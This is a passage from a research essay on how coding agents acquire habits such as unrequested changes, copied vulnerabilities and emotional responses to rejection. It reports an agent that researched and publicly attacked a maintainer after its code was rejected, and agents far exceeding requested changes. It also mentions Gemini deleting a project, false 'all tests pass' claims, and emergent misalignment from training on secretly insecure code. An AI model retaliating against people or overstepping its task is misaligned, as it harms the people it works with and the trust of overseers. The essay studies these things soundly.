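Tests also miss some behaviour that a developer wanted. Goel and colleagues therefore tried a check that also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Under this check, developers scored 97.0% and agents 92.5%. But the check compares the developer's patch with itself, so any change in behaviour that the developer made counts as wanted. When the researchers treated agents' changes in behaviour the same way, agents scored 97.8%. These results don't show whether agents or people make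 more unrequested changes.

Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks of agent-written code that the researchers examined closely, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on an input that the issue never mentioned. Agents wrote 83% of this code as part of the fix itself, and almost none of it was left over from debugging.

### Agents in real projects

No one seems to have published a tangling rate for agents' commits in real projects. Tian and colleagues describe two extreme cases. In one, the issue was to remove three lines of unused code, but the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. In the other, the task was to increase a time limit in an unreliable test, and the agent added so much defensive code that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

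These cases show how far an agent can go beyond the request, but not how often agents do so. The researchers also mention an earlier study of 15,451 refactorings in open-source Java projects, which found that agents mostly make small edits such as renaming a parameter. That study covered only intentional refactoring, so it doesn't measure how often agents exceed the request. The size of agents' commits doesn't measure this either, because a small commit can still mix two purposes.

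### Splitting or trimming an agent's patch

If an agent has already made a tangled patch, a program can split it into separate commits, but the software may not run after each one. Suppose one edit replaces the only available database and another changes the default setting to match. If they are in separate commits, the software fails after the first commit, whichever edit it contains.

RucTangle, a system by Jiang and colleagues, has an agent group the edits by purpose and put the commits in order. After each commit, it checks that the project's tests can at least load. If they can't, it first tries a different order, then asks the agent for a new grouping, and finally merges neighbouring commits. On 131 patches by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, every resulting history passed this check. Four other methods produced histories with at least one broken step in 20.6% to 37.4% of cases.

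The researchers then gave two other agents 453 patches that had broken existing tests. When RucTangle split the patches into commits, one agent's repair rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. RucTangle also tested the intermediate versions of the code to find the commit that probably caused the fault, so the gains didn't come from splitting alone. Two other splitting methods gave smaller gains. In one case, a misleading commit message made an agent keep doubting a correct repair.

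Splitting a patch makes unrequested changes easier to see but doesn't remove them. Goel and colleagues asked each model to justify every part of its own patch and drop whatever it couldn't justify. By their stricter check, the models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, though about a third of what they dropped was needed. Removing blocks that weren't needed to pass the agent's and the project's tests caught 67.3% of the unneeded code, but 11% of the patches then failed the task.

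### Did agents learn this from people?

Tian and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned tangled refactoring from open-source commits. If agents refactored as often as the people who fixed these issues, about 37% of their patches would contain a refactoring. The actual figure is 21%, which is weak evidence against the idea that agents simply copy how often people refactor.

If agents imitate how often people refactor, their rate should match the one in their training text, which may be quite different from the rate in 128 benchmark fixes. Tian and colleagues cite a dataset in which 15.8% of commits contain tangled refactorings, and Herbold and colleagues found refactoring in 7.8% of bug-fixing commits. If the rate in the training text were closer to those figures, agents would refactor more often than the people they learned from. The studies count refactorings differently, so neither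 comparison is reliable.

The agents' lower rate could also have other causes. The task prompt may have asked for a small fix, while the developers were free to tidy their own projects. But Goel and colleagues cite a study in which asking for small fixes barely reduced the size of agents' patches, so the prompt may not fully explain the gap. Limits on patch size in the training data would remove many of the broadest tangled changes. Many of the agents' patches also failed, and an agent that gives up early has less chance to refactor.

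Rewards for passing tests could have a more selective effect, because they penalise a refactoring that breaks the program but not a harmless one. This would discourage changes to methods while leaving agents free to name parts of expressions. The Java patches roughly fit that pattern, but nobody has tested the explanation.

Differences between models suggest that training affects how often they make unrequested changes. In Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task. In the Java study, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro refactored in 11% of its patches, while the reasoning version, Doubao-1.5-thinking, did so in 25%. The two may share much of their training text, in which case later training would be the more likely cause. A similar pair from DeepSeek refactored at almost the same rate.

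How often a model refactors also depends on the harness. The same 12 models refactored in 14.68% of their patches in OpenHands and 25.85% in SWE-agent. Their training text can't explain that difference, though accidents like the one in Gson may account for part of it.

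## Case reports: hostility after a rejected contribution and self-reproach after failed debugging

Researchers have far fewer examples of agents attacking a maintainer or despairing over a bug than of refactorings and false completion claims, which are common enough to count. Public discussion of such hostility and despair is based largely on two cases. In February 2026, an agent published an article attacking a maintainer who had rejected its code. In 2025, Google's Gemini called itself a disgrace after failing to fix a program. In both cases, some observers thought the model was copying what people write online.

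### How people respond to rejection

For *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021), Ferreira, Cheng and Adams read 1,545 emails about rejected patches (proposed code changes) on the mailing list for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They call an email uncivil if at least one sentence has an unnecessarily disrespectful tone. They list seven forms of incivility: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, threats and vulgarity. The definition covers even mild remarks such as "Only about a year and a half late, nice!", which counts as irony.

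Even so, only 112 of the emails (7.25%) were uncivil, and 89% were purely technical. Maintainers, who do the rejecting, wrote 86 of the uncivil emails, and contributors wrote 26. One of those contributors complained that a maintainer had rejected 146 suggestions "so easily". When a maintainer was uncivil, the contributor was uncivil in return in 10 of 86 cases. More often they dropped the matter (24 cases), made the requested changes (19) or continued politely (18). Rejected contributors therefore seldom reply with hostility, even on a list where several maintainers are known for blunt language.

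Larger studies measure toxicity, which leaves out much of the irony and impatience. In *The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025), an automatic detector flagged 0.74% of 101.5 million GitHub pull request comments. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) found toxicity in 0.76% of 124,757 issue and pull request conversations, using a language model to label them and checking the doubtful cases by hand.

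Both studies found more toxicity in rejected pull requests. The table shows the share of pull requests with at least one toxic comment by anyone. The older study's figures are the ones Rahman and colleagues quote.

| Study | Accepted pull requests | Pull requests not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sarker and colleagues | 2.47% | 3.26% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.23% | 1.19% |

Part of the difference between the studies comes from their definitions. The detector in the older study counts swearing as toxic even if the target is the writer's own code, and 58% of the toxic comments that the researchers checked contained profanity. The newer study distinguishes attacks on people from harsh words about software. It also covers only popular projects with a code of conduct or at least one locked conversation, so their maintainers may moderate more actively than most.

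Keeping only accepted pull requests, as Clean-PR does, would remove most of the hostility from the newer sample, where only about a quarter of the toxic pull requests were accepted. In the older data, it would lower the rate of hostility only slightly.

In both studies, rejection rarely leads to abuse. Nearly 99% of the rejected pull requests in the newer sample had no toxic comments. A model that imitated responses in proportion to how often they occur would therefore reply calmly almost every time.

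### An article about a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog attacking him. In a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, and says it contained invented facts.

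MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through its own accounts for days with little supervision. Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The agent published the article 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch and published an apology before the stretch ended. Afterwards, it kept submitting code to other projects.

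The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in a later post in the series. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently about the work, and set its own reminders to check for replies on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

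Much of this account has no independent support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent published the article after Shambaugh rejected its code | Public posts and GitHub records |
| The agent's account was active around the clock | GitHub activity data |
| The agent used the published personality file | Nearly matching copies from the operator and the agent, but no history of edits |
| The operator neither ordered the article nor read it before publication | The operator's word |
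| The operator asked for more professional behaviour only afterwards | The operator's word and a confused comment by the agent |
| Models from several companies ran the agent at different times | The operator's word |

The agent's comment is weak support because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. The operator's statement is also flawed because, as published, it includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the sentences on either side are denials.

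### The personality file

OpenClaw agents start each session by reading SOUL.md, a file that describes their character and that they can edit. Shambaugh published MJ Rathbun's version, which opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech, as well as the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you."

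The file also includes the instructions "Don't be an asshole" and "charm over cruelty", so its instructions conflict. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks used to get around a model's safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone.

The file could explain why the agent fought back, but it doesn't mention maintainers or articles. The operator's other instructions may explain why the attack took the form of an article. An agent told to blog frequently and document its dealings on GitHub would have reason to write about a rejection. If it has also been told not to back down, it is likely to write an angry post. The operator may therefore have made the article likely without asking for it.

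It isn't clear who wrote the personality file. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a person, while other lines read like a model's writing. The operator doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and may have picked up ideas there. If the agent added the combative lines itself, the file would be partly a product of the model's behaviour as well as a cause of it.

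### Human direction

The operator may also have ordered the attack or approved it in advance. Shambaugh puts the probability of this at 20%, with a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own and 5% that a person pretended to be an agent.

His evidence for autonomy includes the speed of the research, the style of the article, the later apology and the absence of further attacks. The speed and style suggest that a model wrote the text, and the activity data suggest that a program was running. But neither shows whose idea the article was, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any time during those 59 hours. The apology and the lack of further attacks are better evidence against a deliberate campaign, though an operator alarmed by the reaction might also have ended one.

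On the other hand, the operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly, and left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. A complete log of the operator's messages would help settle the question, but Shambaugh has only the agent's public activity. His 75% is a reasonable personal estimate by the target of the attack, but the evidence would also support a somewhat lower number.

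### Stories about gatekeepers

The agent may have learned from human writing what an aggrieved contributor is supposed to say. People have long accused maintainers of gatekeeping, or keeping outsiders' work out to protect their own position. Sarker and colleagues found that 3.2% of the toxic comments they examined were *entitled*, making demands of others as if the writer were owed something. An earlier study they cite found entitlement in 25% of 100 sampled GitHub issues, but maintainers had locked those issues, often because of such behaviour. Developers have also written blog posts about leaving hostile projects.

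A model that has been told to play a proud programmer can draw on this material when someone rejects its code. One reader of Shambaugh's blog argued this, writing that the agent "just is responding the way it sees other responses on the internet". This would be contextual imitation, in which the personality file determines the character and the model bases that character's responses on what people have written.

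Imitation of the most common human behaviour is a much poorer explanation, because most people respond to rejection with technical arguments or silence. Those who lash out usually write a rude comment, and few research the maintainer and publish an article. If examples of human behaviour contributed to the attack, something must have steered the model towards unusual ones.

That explanation is hard to test. If the operator did switch between models from several companies, outsiders don't know which one wrote the article, so they can't examine its training data or compare it with its base model. The personality file is the best-documented influence because outsiders can read it. But even if the file plausibly influenced the article, that doesn't show that the same model would have stayed polite with a different file.

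### Gemini's self-reproach

In the Gemini case, the model repeatedly failed to fix a program and called itself a disgrace. No operator is known to have wanted a combative character. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) also cites reports of Gemini deleting an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth.

A forum user suggested that the model had learned its despairing messages from programmers, who leave similar comments in their own code. Google called the behaviour a looping bug.

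Both could be right. Once a model has written one self-critical sentence, another becomes more likely, and this can repeat. That loop explains why the model kept going, but not why the first sentence was about being a disgrace.

Programmers do criticise themselves in writing. Among 532 toxic comments that Sarker and colleagues checked by hand, 12.6% were self-deprecating, such as a promise to fix something "when I fix my shitty code". Given the detector's overall rate and accuracy, that is roughly one pull request comment in 1,200. The real rate of self-criticism is higher, because the researchers counted it only if it included strong language. They also didn't examine comments inside code, which the forum user thought were the source of the despair.

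The styles don't match very well, though. The human example is short and casual, while in tests by Soligo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash offered "my deepest, most sincere apologies" for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. This sounds more like a grovelling letter to a customer than a programmer's comment, and the model could have picked it up in post-training that rewarded apologies. Comparing styles can't settle whether it did, but researchers can test a model before and after post-training.

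### Distress before and after post-training

Soligo and colleagues first measured how readily different models express distress. They gave each model a task, such as a number puzzle with no solution, and rejected every answer with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." A second model then scored the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. The score measures only the language, and the researchers do not claim that the models feel anything.

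The largest Gemma model tested, one of Google's open models, had an average distress score of 1.5 on its first reply and 5.5 on its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached high distress, defined as a score of at least 5. Gemini models also showed elevated distress. For the models from other developers, including Claude, GPT and Grok, the share of high-distress conversations was below 1%.

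The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models can't hold a chat, so the researchers gave every model the same reply openings to continue. They took 20 distressed replies from Gemma and cut them off at the first emotional words. For the puzzles, they also cut replies off after 20 tokens, to see whether a model would introduce distress from a neutral start. Another model paraphrased the openings to remove Gemma's style.

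The three base models expressed similar amounts of distress, especially on the number puzzles. On text questions, 14% of replies from OLMo's base model showed high distress, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Post-training raised distress in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From a neutral opening, high distress appeared in 2% of replies from Gemma's base model and 6% from its post-trained version. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never reached high distress.

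This is good evidence against one version of the forum user's theory. If Gemma expressed more despair than other models because its pretraining text contained more of it, its base model should also have expressed more than the other base models, but it didn't. All three base models could, however, continue a distressed reply in the same tone, which they presumably learned to do from human writing. Post-training may then have determined how often Gemma used that tone.

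The experiment has several weaknesses. The openings came from only 20 replies, all by Gemma, and paraphrasing may not have removed everything that made them easy for Gemma to continue. None of the tasks involved debugging a program. The researchers did not test a base version of Gemini, so their explanation for Gemini rests on its resemblance to Gemma. All three researchers also have ties to Anthropic, which competes with Google, although a second judge model from OpenAI mostly agreed with the scores.

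In a further test, the researchers paired 280 distressed replies by Gemma with calm replies to the same questions, then used *direct preference optimisation* to train the model to prefer the calm ones. The share of replies with high distress fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on kinds of question that weren't in the training pairs. Reassuring the model in the prompt worked less well, leaving high distress in 10.5% of replies to three-turn puzzles. The test shows that a little post-training can remove the habit, but it doesn't identify which part of Google's training strengthened it.

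Two later papers support the link with rejection. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extended the conversations to 20 turns and told a Gemma model that it could run a command to delete itself. In conversations without rejections, the model never used the command. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found that rejection without insults raised frustration in all three settings where the researchers used it. Rejection also led to more rule-breaking, but it didn't make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

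### How agents usually take rejection

On GitHub, an agent often has little to react to. In one sample, maintainers apparently closed most of the rejected agent pull requests without explaining why. An agent may also have finished running before its pull request is closed. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had standing reminders to check for replies and a blog where it could respond.

Nobody seems to have published a rate of hostile replies by agents. Watanabe and colleagues measured the tone of people's comments on agents' pull requests, not the tone of the agents' replies. Researchers also haven't yet properly tested whether agents defend correct code against a mistaken reviewer, which would be a useful habit and shouldn't count as hostility.

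At the human rate in Rahman and colleagues' sample, 1.19%, about 60 of 5,000 rejected agent pull requests would have a toxic comment. But in a human thread the toxic comment may come from either side, and many agents never reply, so if agents copied people, they should write well under 60 hostile replies. Finding none would therefore be only weak evidence against imitation.

The best evidence on typical behaviour comes from laboratory tests by Soligo and colleagues, in which models from developers other than Google almost always stayed calm, even after seven rejections in a row. Those models had no combative personality file and no means of publishing an article, so the tests can't rule out another attack like MJ Rathbun's. But they show that rejection alone doesn't usually provoke a strong emotional response.

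The matplotlib case can't provide a rate either, because people heard about it only because it was extraordinary. If an agent has a probability $p$ of retaliating after each rejection, the chance of at least one attack in $n$ rejections is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

One famous case is compatible with an attack rate of either 1 in 100,000 rejections or 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 rejections, the lower rate gives a 63% chance of at least one attack. The higher rate would produce about 100 attacks, but the public might still hear of only one if the other targets had no popular blog or didn't realise that an agent had written the attack.

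A single case can show that something is possible. Shambaugh's records show that an agent's account can publish a researched personal attack within hours of starting work. If the operator is telling the truth, this can happen without a malicious instruction, so developers can't assume that only malicious users will cause such attacks. The Gemini case shows that a commercial model can express self-reproach during ordinary programming work.

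Neither case shows what caused the behavior, but both suggest experiments. Researchers have already reproduced the self-reproach in Gemma and changed it through training. For the matplotlib case, they could run several models with MJ Rathbun's personality file and with OpenClaw's default one, reject their code many times, and count the attacks under each file. If the attacks appeared only with MJ Rathbun's file, the file would be a cause. If they appeared with both, the next possible causes to test would be the instruction to blog and the models' training.

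## Experiments that change the prompt or the training data

The most reliable way to find the cause of a habit is to change one possible cause and hold everything else fixed. Anyone can change the prompt, even for a closed model, so contextual imitation is the easiest of the four explanations to test. Changing the training data costs far more, and only people who train models can do it.

### Buggy examples in the prompt

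The first well-known test of this kind appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). OpenAI's researchers tested Codex, a code-completion model whose name the company later reused for its coding agent. They asked the model for short Python functions and placed three solved problems above each request. In some prompts the three solutions were correct, and in others each had a subtle bug. For example, one buggy function, meant to list the planets between two given planets, works for Mercury and Uranus but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury because it assumes the first planet is nearer the sun.

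The researchers ran 158 problems with each kind of prompt and tested the resulting code. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

It may seem odd that larger models suffered more. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that in training text, buggy code tends to come before more buggy code, so a model that predicts text well should expect further bugs. Suppose half of all programmers put a subtle bug in 10% of their functions and the other half in 60%. After three buggy functions by one author, the probability that the author belongs to the careless half is

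$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.1^3} = 99.5\%,$$

and the next function has a 60% chance of a bug. After three correct functions, the chance is only 14%. A small model that can't recognise subtle bugs can't tell the two kinds of author apart, and would predict 35% either way. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, but they were also better at noticing what kind of code they were continuing.

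A later experiment found a much bigger drop, but it is weaker evidence of imitation. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had models finish functions that someone else had started, some of which had one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus. CodeGen-2B, a small open model, solved 54.9% of the problems with a correct beginning, 3.1% with a reversed operator, and 9.3% with no beginning. But the model had to build on the faulty line, so a sensible ending could still fail the tests. When a second model first rewrote the most suspicious line, the score with a reversed operator rose to 24.9%.

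*Comment Traps* (2025) found a similar weakness in two later products, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Both tools wrote more defective code when their context included commented-out defective code, and they also completed defects that the commented-out code contained only in part. Telling them to ignore that code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

### Insecure code elsewhere in the repository

A coding agent chooses which files to read, so it could in principle skip the bad examples. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether current agents do. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error, deleted the code there, and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code existed elsewhere in each project, and the researchers prepared two versions of the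 project, one where that code had the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. They then tested the agents' code with an input known to trigger the original error.

All five agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure projects, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

These numbers combine two effects, since a good example helps the agent and a bad one harms it. The C and C++ tasks had no neutral version that could separate them. A second experiment separated them by having agents write a new web service in a project that was either empty or already contained up to five others. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing services lowered the share of new services that were correct and secure by 3.4 points, and secure existing services raised it by 4.4 points.

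The effect is probably smaller here because the agents didn't need the other services to do their work, whereas in the C and C++ projects they had to read the surrounding code. The researchers also picked C and C++ tasks with a close match elsewhere in the project, so 35.4 points is not an estimate of the effect in everyday programming.

Sun and colleagues also tried neighbours with flaws that the new service couldn't have, such as a database flaw next to a service with no database. These neighbours made little consistent difference. If the agents had been inferring a careless author from the insecure code, as the Codex result suggests, their own code should have become less secure in general. Instead, they seem to look for code that does a similar job and reuse its pattern. Today's agents may therefore imitate their context more narrowly than models did in 2021.

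Instructions changed how much the C and C++ agents copied.

| Instruction added to the task | Gap between secure and insecure projects, across five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the repository's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid bringing in bugs, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

The second row matters for products that tell their agents to match the surrounding code, as Claude Code does for comments, because an instruction meant to keep a project consistent can also spread its faults. The warning about bugs also had a drawback in the web services, where agents given it benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style.

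The agents could recognize most of the flaws they copied. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases the agents cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but these answers are consistent with the experiment's result. The agents rarely mentioned the danger unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five agents never did.

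### Harmless conventions and messy code

Good programmers want to avoid security flaws, but many working habits are closer to matters of taste. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such choices, for example whether a web service returns a task's number as `1` or `"1"`. They first removed all relevant examples from a small project and recorded what four agents did by default. All four made the same choice in each of six cases. The researchers then rewrote the existing code to use the opposite choice throughout, and the agents followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

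That near-perfect score is partly due to the prompt, which instructed the agents to follow the existing code's conventions. The result shows that agents can detect a convention and drop their own preference, but not that they would do so without that instruction.

The experiment is more informative about which code the agents treat as the convention. The new function belonged to the part of the codebase that handles tasks. When the three existing task files used the unusual choice and the three project files did not, agents adopted it in 96% of trials. When only the project files used it, agents adopted it in 4%. In some settings, moving a single example from one task file to another changed adoption from 0% to 100%. Because an agent may copy only from one or two files near its work, a researcher who compares messy and tidy repositories could miss contextual imitation by averaging over a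 whole repository.

An agent also has to open those files. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through several rounds of work on the same repository. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first round but only 35.4% in the fifth, and they often failed to build on the existing code. In a long session, an agent may drift back to its own habits because it reads less of the repository's code.

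Messy code doesn't always make an agent do worse work, either. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made cleaner and messier versions of six repositories, keeping their behavior identical, and ran Claude Code on 33 tasks in both. It solved about as many tasks in the messy versions but used 7 to 8% fewer tokens in the clean ones. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the program they used to measure cleanliness, so the company has an interest in the token result. None of their ten measurements counts faults in the code Claude Code added. Running the same program on that code would show whether the agent had copied the mess.

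These experiments vary code but not the project's old commit messages, review comments or closed issues, so the evidence that agents copy a repository's coding patterns doesn't yet cover how they report their work.

### Correlations with training data

A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in its prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models Java code that stopped just before a line with a known historical bug. Of the mistakes the models made on the next line, 44.44% matched the historical bug character for character, as did 82.61% of GPT-4o's.

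The models may have memorised the old, buggy line from public repositories, but they may also have made the same natural mistake as the original programmer. In one case, a program needed data from two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and both the programmer and GPT-3.5 used `p1` twice. The corrected line had also been public, so exposure alone doesn't explain why a model would choose the wrong one.

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells (signs of poor design, such as very long functions) in models' code correlate strongly with those in people's code, and suggests that the training data caused them. This explanation has a similar problem, because a difficult task could lead both people and models to write long functions. The correlation would then appear even if the training data contained no badly designed programs.

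Settling this requires changing the training data, as *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) does. It uses language models to remove code smells from a training set, then tests whether models trained on that set write cleaner code. Its full title claims an improvement in performance. Of the training experiments here, this one comes closest to testing a habit, though it concerns how code is designed, not how a developer describes or reviews it. Tao and colleagues' removal of noisy commit messages, described earlier, is a small precedent for changing the data on how developers describe their code.

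### Fine-tuning on commits and on insecure code

*OctoPack*, the project behind CommitPackFT, fine-tuned open models on ordinary conversations and on commits, with the commit message as the instruction and the changed code as the answer. The models got better at fixing bugs, as intended. But as with AgentPack, the messages were only inputs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models had picked up the programmers' style.

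In a better-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

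The comparison with the class suggests that the models learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly write such code. If so, some working habits should be riskier to learn than others. Writing "fix bug" is lazy but deceives nobody, while writing "All tests pass" without running them is closer to secretly writing insecure code. Training on agentic traces with false completion reports might therefore affect a model's honesty in other tasks. This is a guess, since the experiment used neither kind of example.

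*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common countermeasures, such as mixing the insecure code with examples of good behaviour, can hide the spread so that it appears only in certain contexts. The researchers also had to discard answers that consisted of Python code before scoring the rest. Tests for a habit learned from GitHub should therefore include prompts that look like GitHub pages as well as ordinary chat requests. A model might review politely in a chat window and still write "LGTM" when the prompt looks like an old review thread.

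### Repository data with and without agentic traces

Singhal and colleagues ran one of the few published comparisons that bear directly on developers' records. They mid-trained one copy of a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's blend of pull requests, repositories and agentic traces, and a second copy on the same amount of the blend without the traces. A third copy had no mid-training. All three then had the same full fine-tuning on agent runs.

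| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agentic traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Full blend | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the natural repository data added 0.8 points, and including the traces added another 3.0. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, so the 0.8-point gain may not be real. The traces mattered more when the researchers tested the models in six harnesses. The average score was 48.1% without mid-training, 49.9% with mid-training but no traces, and 59.8% with mid-training that included the traces.

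All of these scores measure ability, not habits. The human records had little influence on the scores and the traces raised them, but neither result shows how much the records or the traces shaped the models' habits.

NVIDIA could find out with fairly little work, because it has already trained the three models. If they still exist, researchers could ask each one to write commit messages, describe pull requests and review changes. The first two models differ mainly in 100 billion tokens of text, most of it from developers' records. A difference in their habits would suggest that this text had an effect strong enough to survive fine-tuning. It wouldn't show which source was responsible, such as review threads or commit messages, and with only one run of each model, the difference could also be due to chance.

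### Matched runs with and without review threads

To isolate the effect of one source, such as review threads, researchers would need to train two groups of models on the same code and pull requests but leave the review threads out of one group's data. None of the training experiments above makes this comparison.

Removing the threads also leaves less text to train on. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) dealt with the same problem in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, where they varied the share of code in pretraining. In one setup, they kept the total amount of text constant, so more code meant less ordinary language. In the other, they kept the amount of ordinary language constant, added code, and compared the result with a model that got the same amount of extra language instead.

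Researchers could test the effect of review threads by replacing them with an equal amount of other text, or by adding them to an otherwise fixed training set. If models trained with the threads showed a habit more often in both experiments, researchers could be fairly confident that the threads caused the difference, rather than the text used in their place.

Petty and colleagues trained five models on each mixture, from different random starting points, and estimate that repeating all the pretraining would take about 750 days on one Google TPU chip. Their models had only 374 million parameters, far too few for a useful coding agent. A test of agents would have to start with a larger base model and change only its mid-training, as NVIDIA did. That base model's training data would probably already include many review threads, so the experiment would measure the effect of adding more.

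The two groups would then need the same post-training, harness and tasks. Researchers should test them both before and after post-training, since post-training might remove a habit the base model had. They should also measure something that review threads are unlikely to affect, such as the length of commit messages. If that also differed between the groups, there was probably some other difference between them that the researchers hadn't intended.

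### How many outputs and how many training runs

Suppose the models trained without review threads approve 5% of defective changes with only "looks good to me", and those trained with them approve 7%. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of reviews needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1126}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}200.$$

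The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the *power* of the test. The formula assumes the reviews are independent. Researchers would learn much less from ten reviews of the same change by the same model than from ten reviews of different changes.

Testing several habits at once requires still more outputs. With six habits and the usual significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 26%. Dividing the threshold by six would fix this, but each group would then need about 3,400 outputs.

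Collecting more outputs can't make up for having only one model in each group. Two models trained on identical data end up slightly different, because training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in a random order. Suppose this makes the approval rate vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that review threads have no effect. A comparison of two single models, with 2,200 reviews from each, would show a statistically significant difference about 40% of the time. More reviews would make this false result more likely, because the researchers would measure an accidental difference between the two models more precisely and mistake it for an effect of the data.

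The remedy is to train several models per group and treat each model as one observation. With the same one-point variation, about six models per group, each writing 2,200 reviews, would give roughly 80% power to detect the rise from 5% to 7%. The one-point figure is invented, so a real project would need a small pilot to estimate the variation. If it were half as large, fewer models would be enough.

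Researchers could run a smaller experiment by filling a large part of the mid-training data with review threads that end in quick approvals. If that raised the approval rate from 5% to 15%, about 140 reviews per group would be enough to detect the change, although each group would still need several models. This result would show that review threads can teach the habit, but not whether the usual amount in a training corpus is enough to do so.

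## Methods for tracing a habit to training documents

Training a dozen models to test one source of text is too expensive to repeat for every suspected source. Training-data attribution instead takes a model that already has the habit and estimates which training documents made that habit more likely. Suppose a model reviews a change with an obvious bug and writes only "looks good to me". A researcher could use several methods to look for the source of that response, and they differ in the access they need and in what they can show.

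| Method | What it takes in | What it computes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The model's output and the training text | Where the same words occur | The training text contained those words |
| Provenance search | A piece of code and a large collection of code | The most similar pieces in the collection | Some possible sources |
| Membership inference | A document and the probabilities the model gives it | How predictable the document is for the model | The document was probably in the training text |
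| Influence functions | The model's parameters, the training text and an example of the habit | The predicted effect of giving one document more weight | Which documents are worth testing |
| Activation-based attribution | The same, but usually with many examples of the habit | How closely each document matches what the examples have in common | Which documents are worth testing |
| Retraining | The training text and the computers to train on it again | The rate of the habit with and without some documents | Those documents affected the habit |

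### Searching for the words or the code

OLMoTrace searches the training text of the open Olmo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) credits what appears to be this system with bringing such searches to a new scale, at an average of 4.5 seconds per query. The search time grows with the logarithm of the corpus size, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step.

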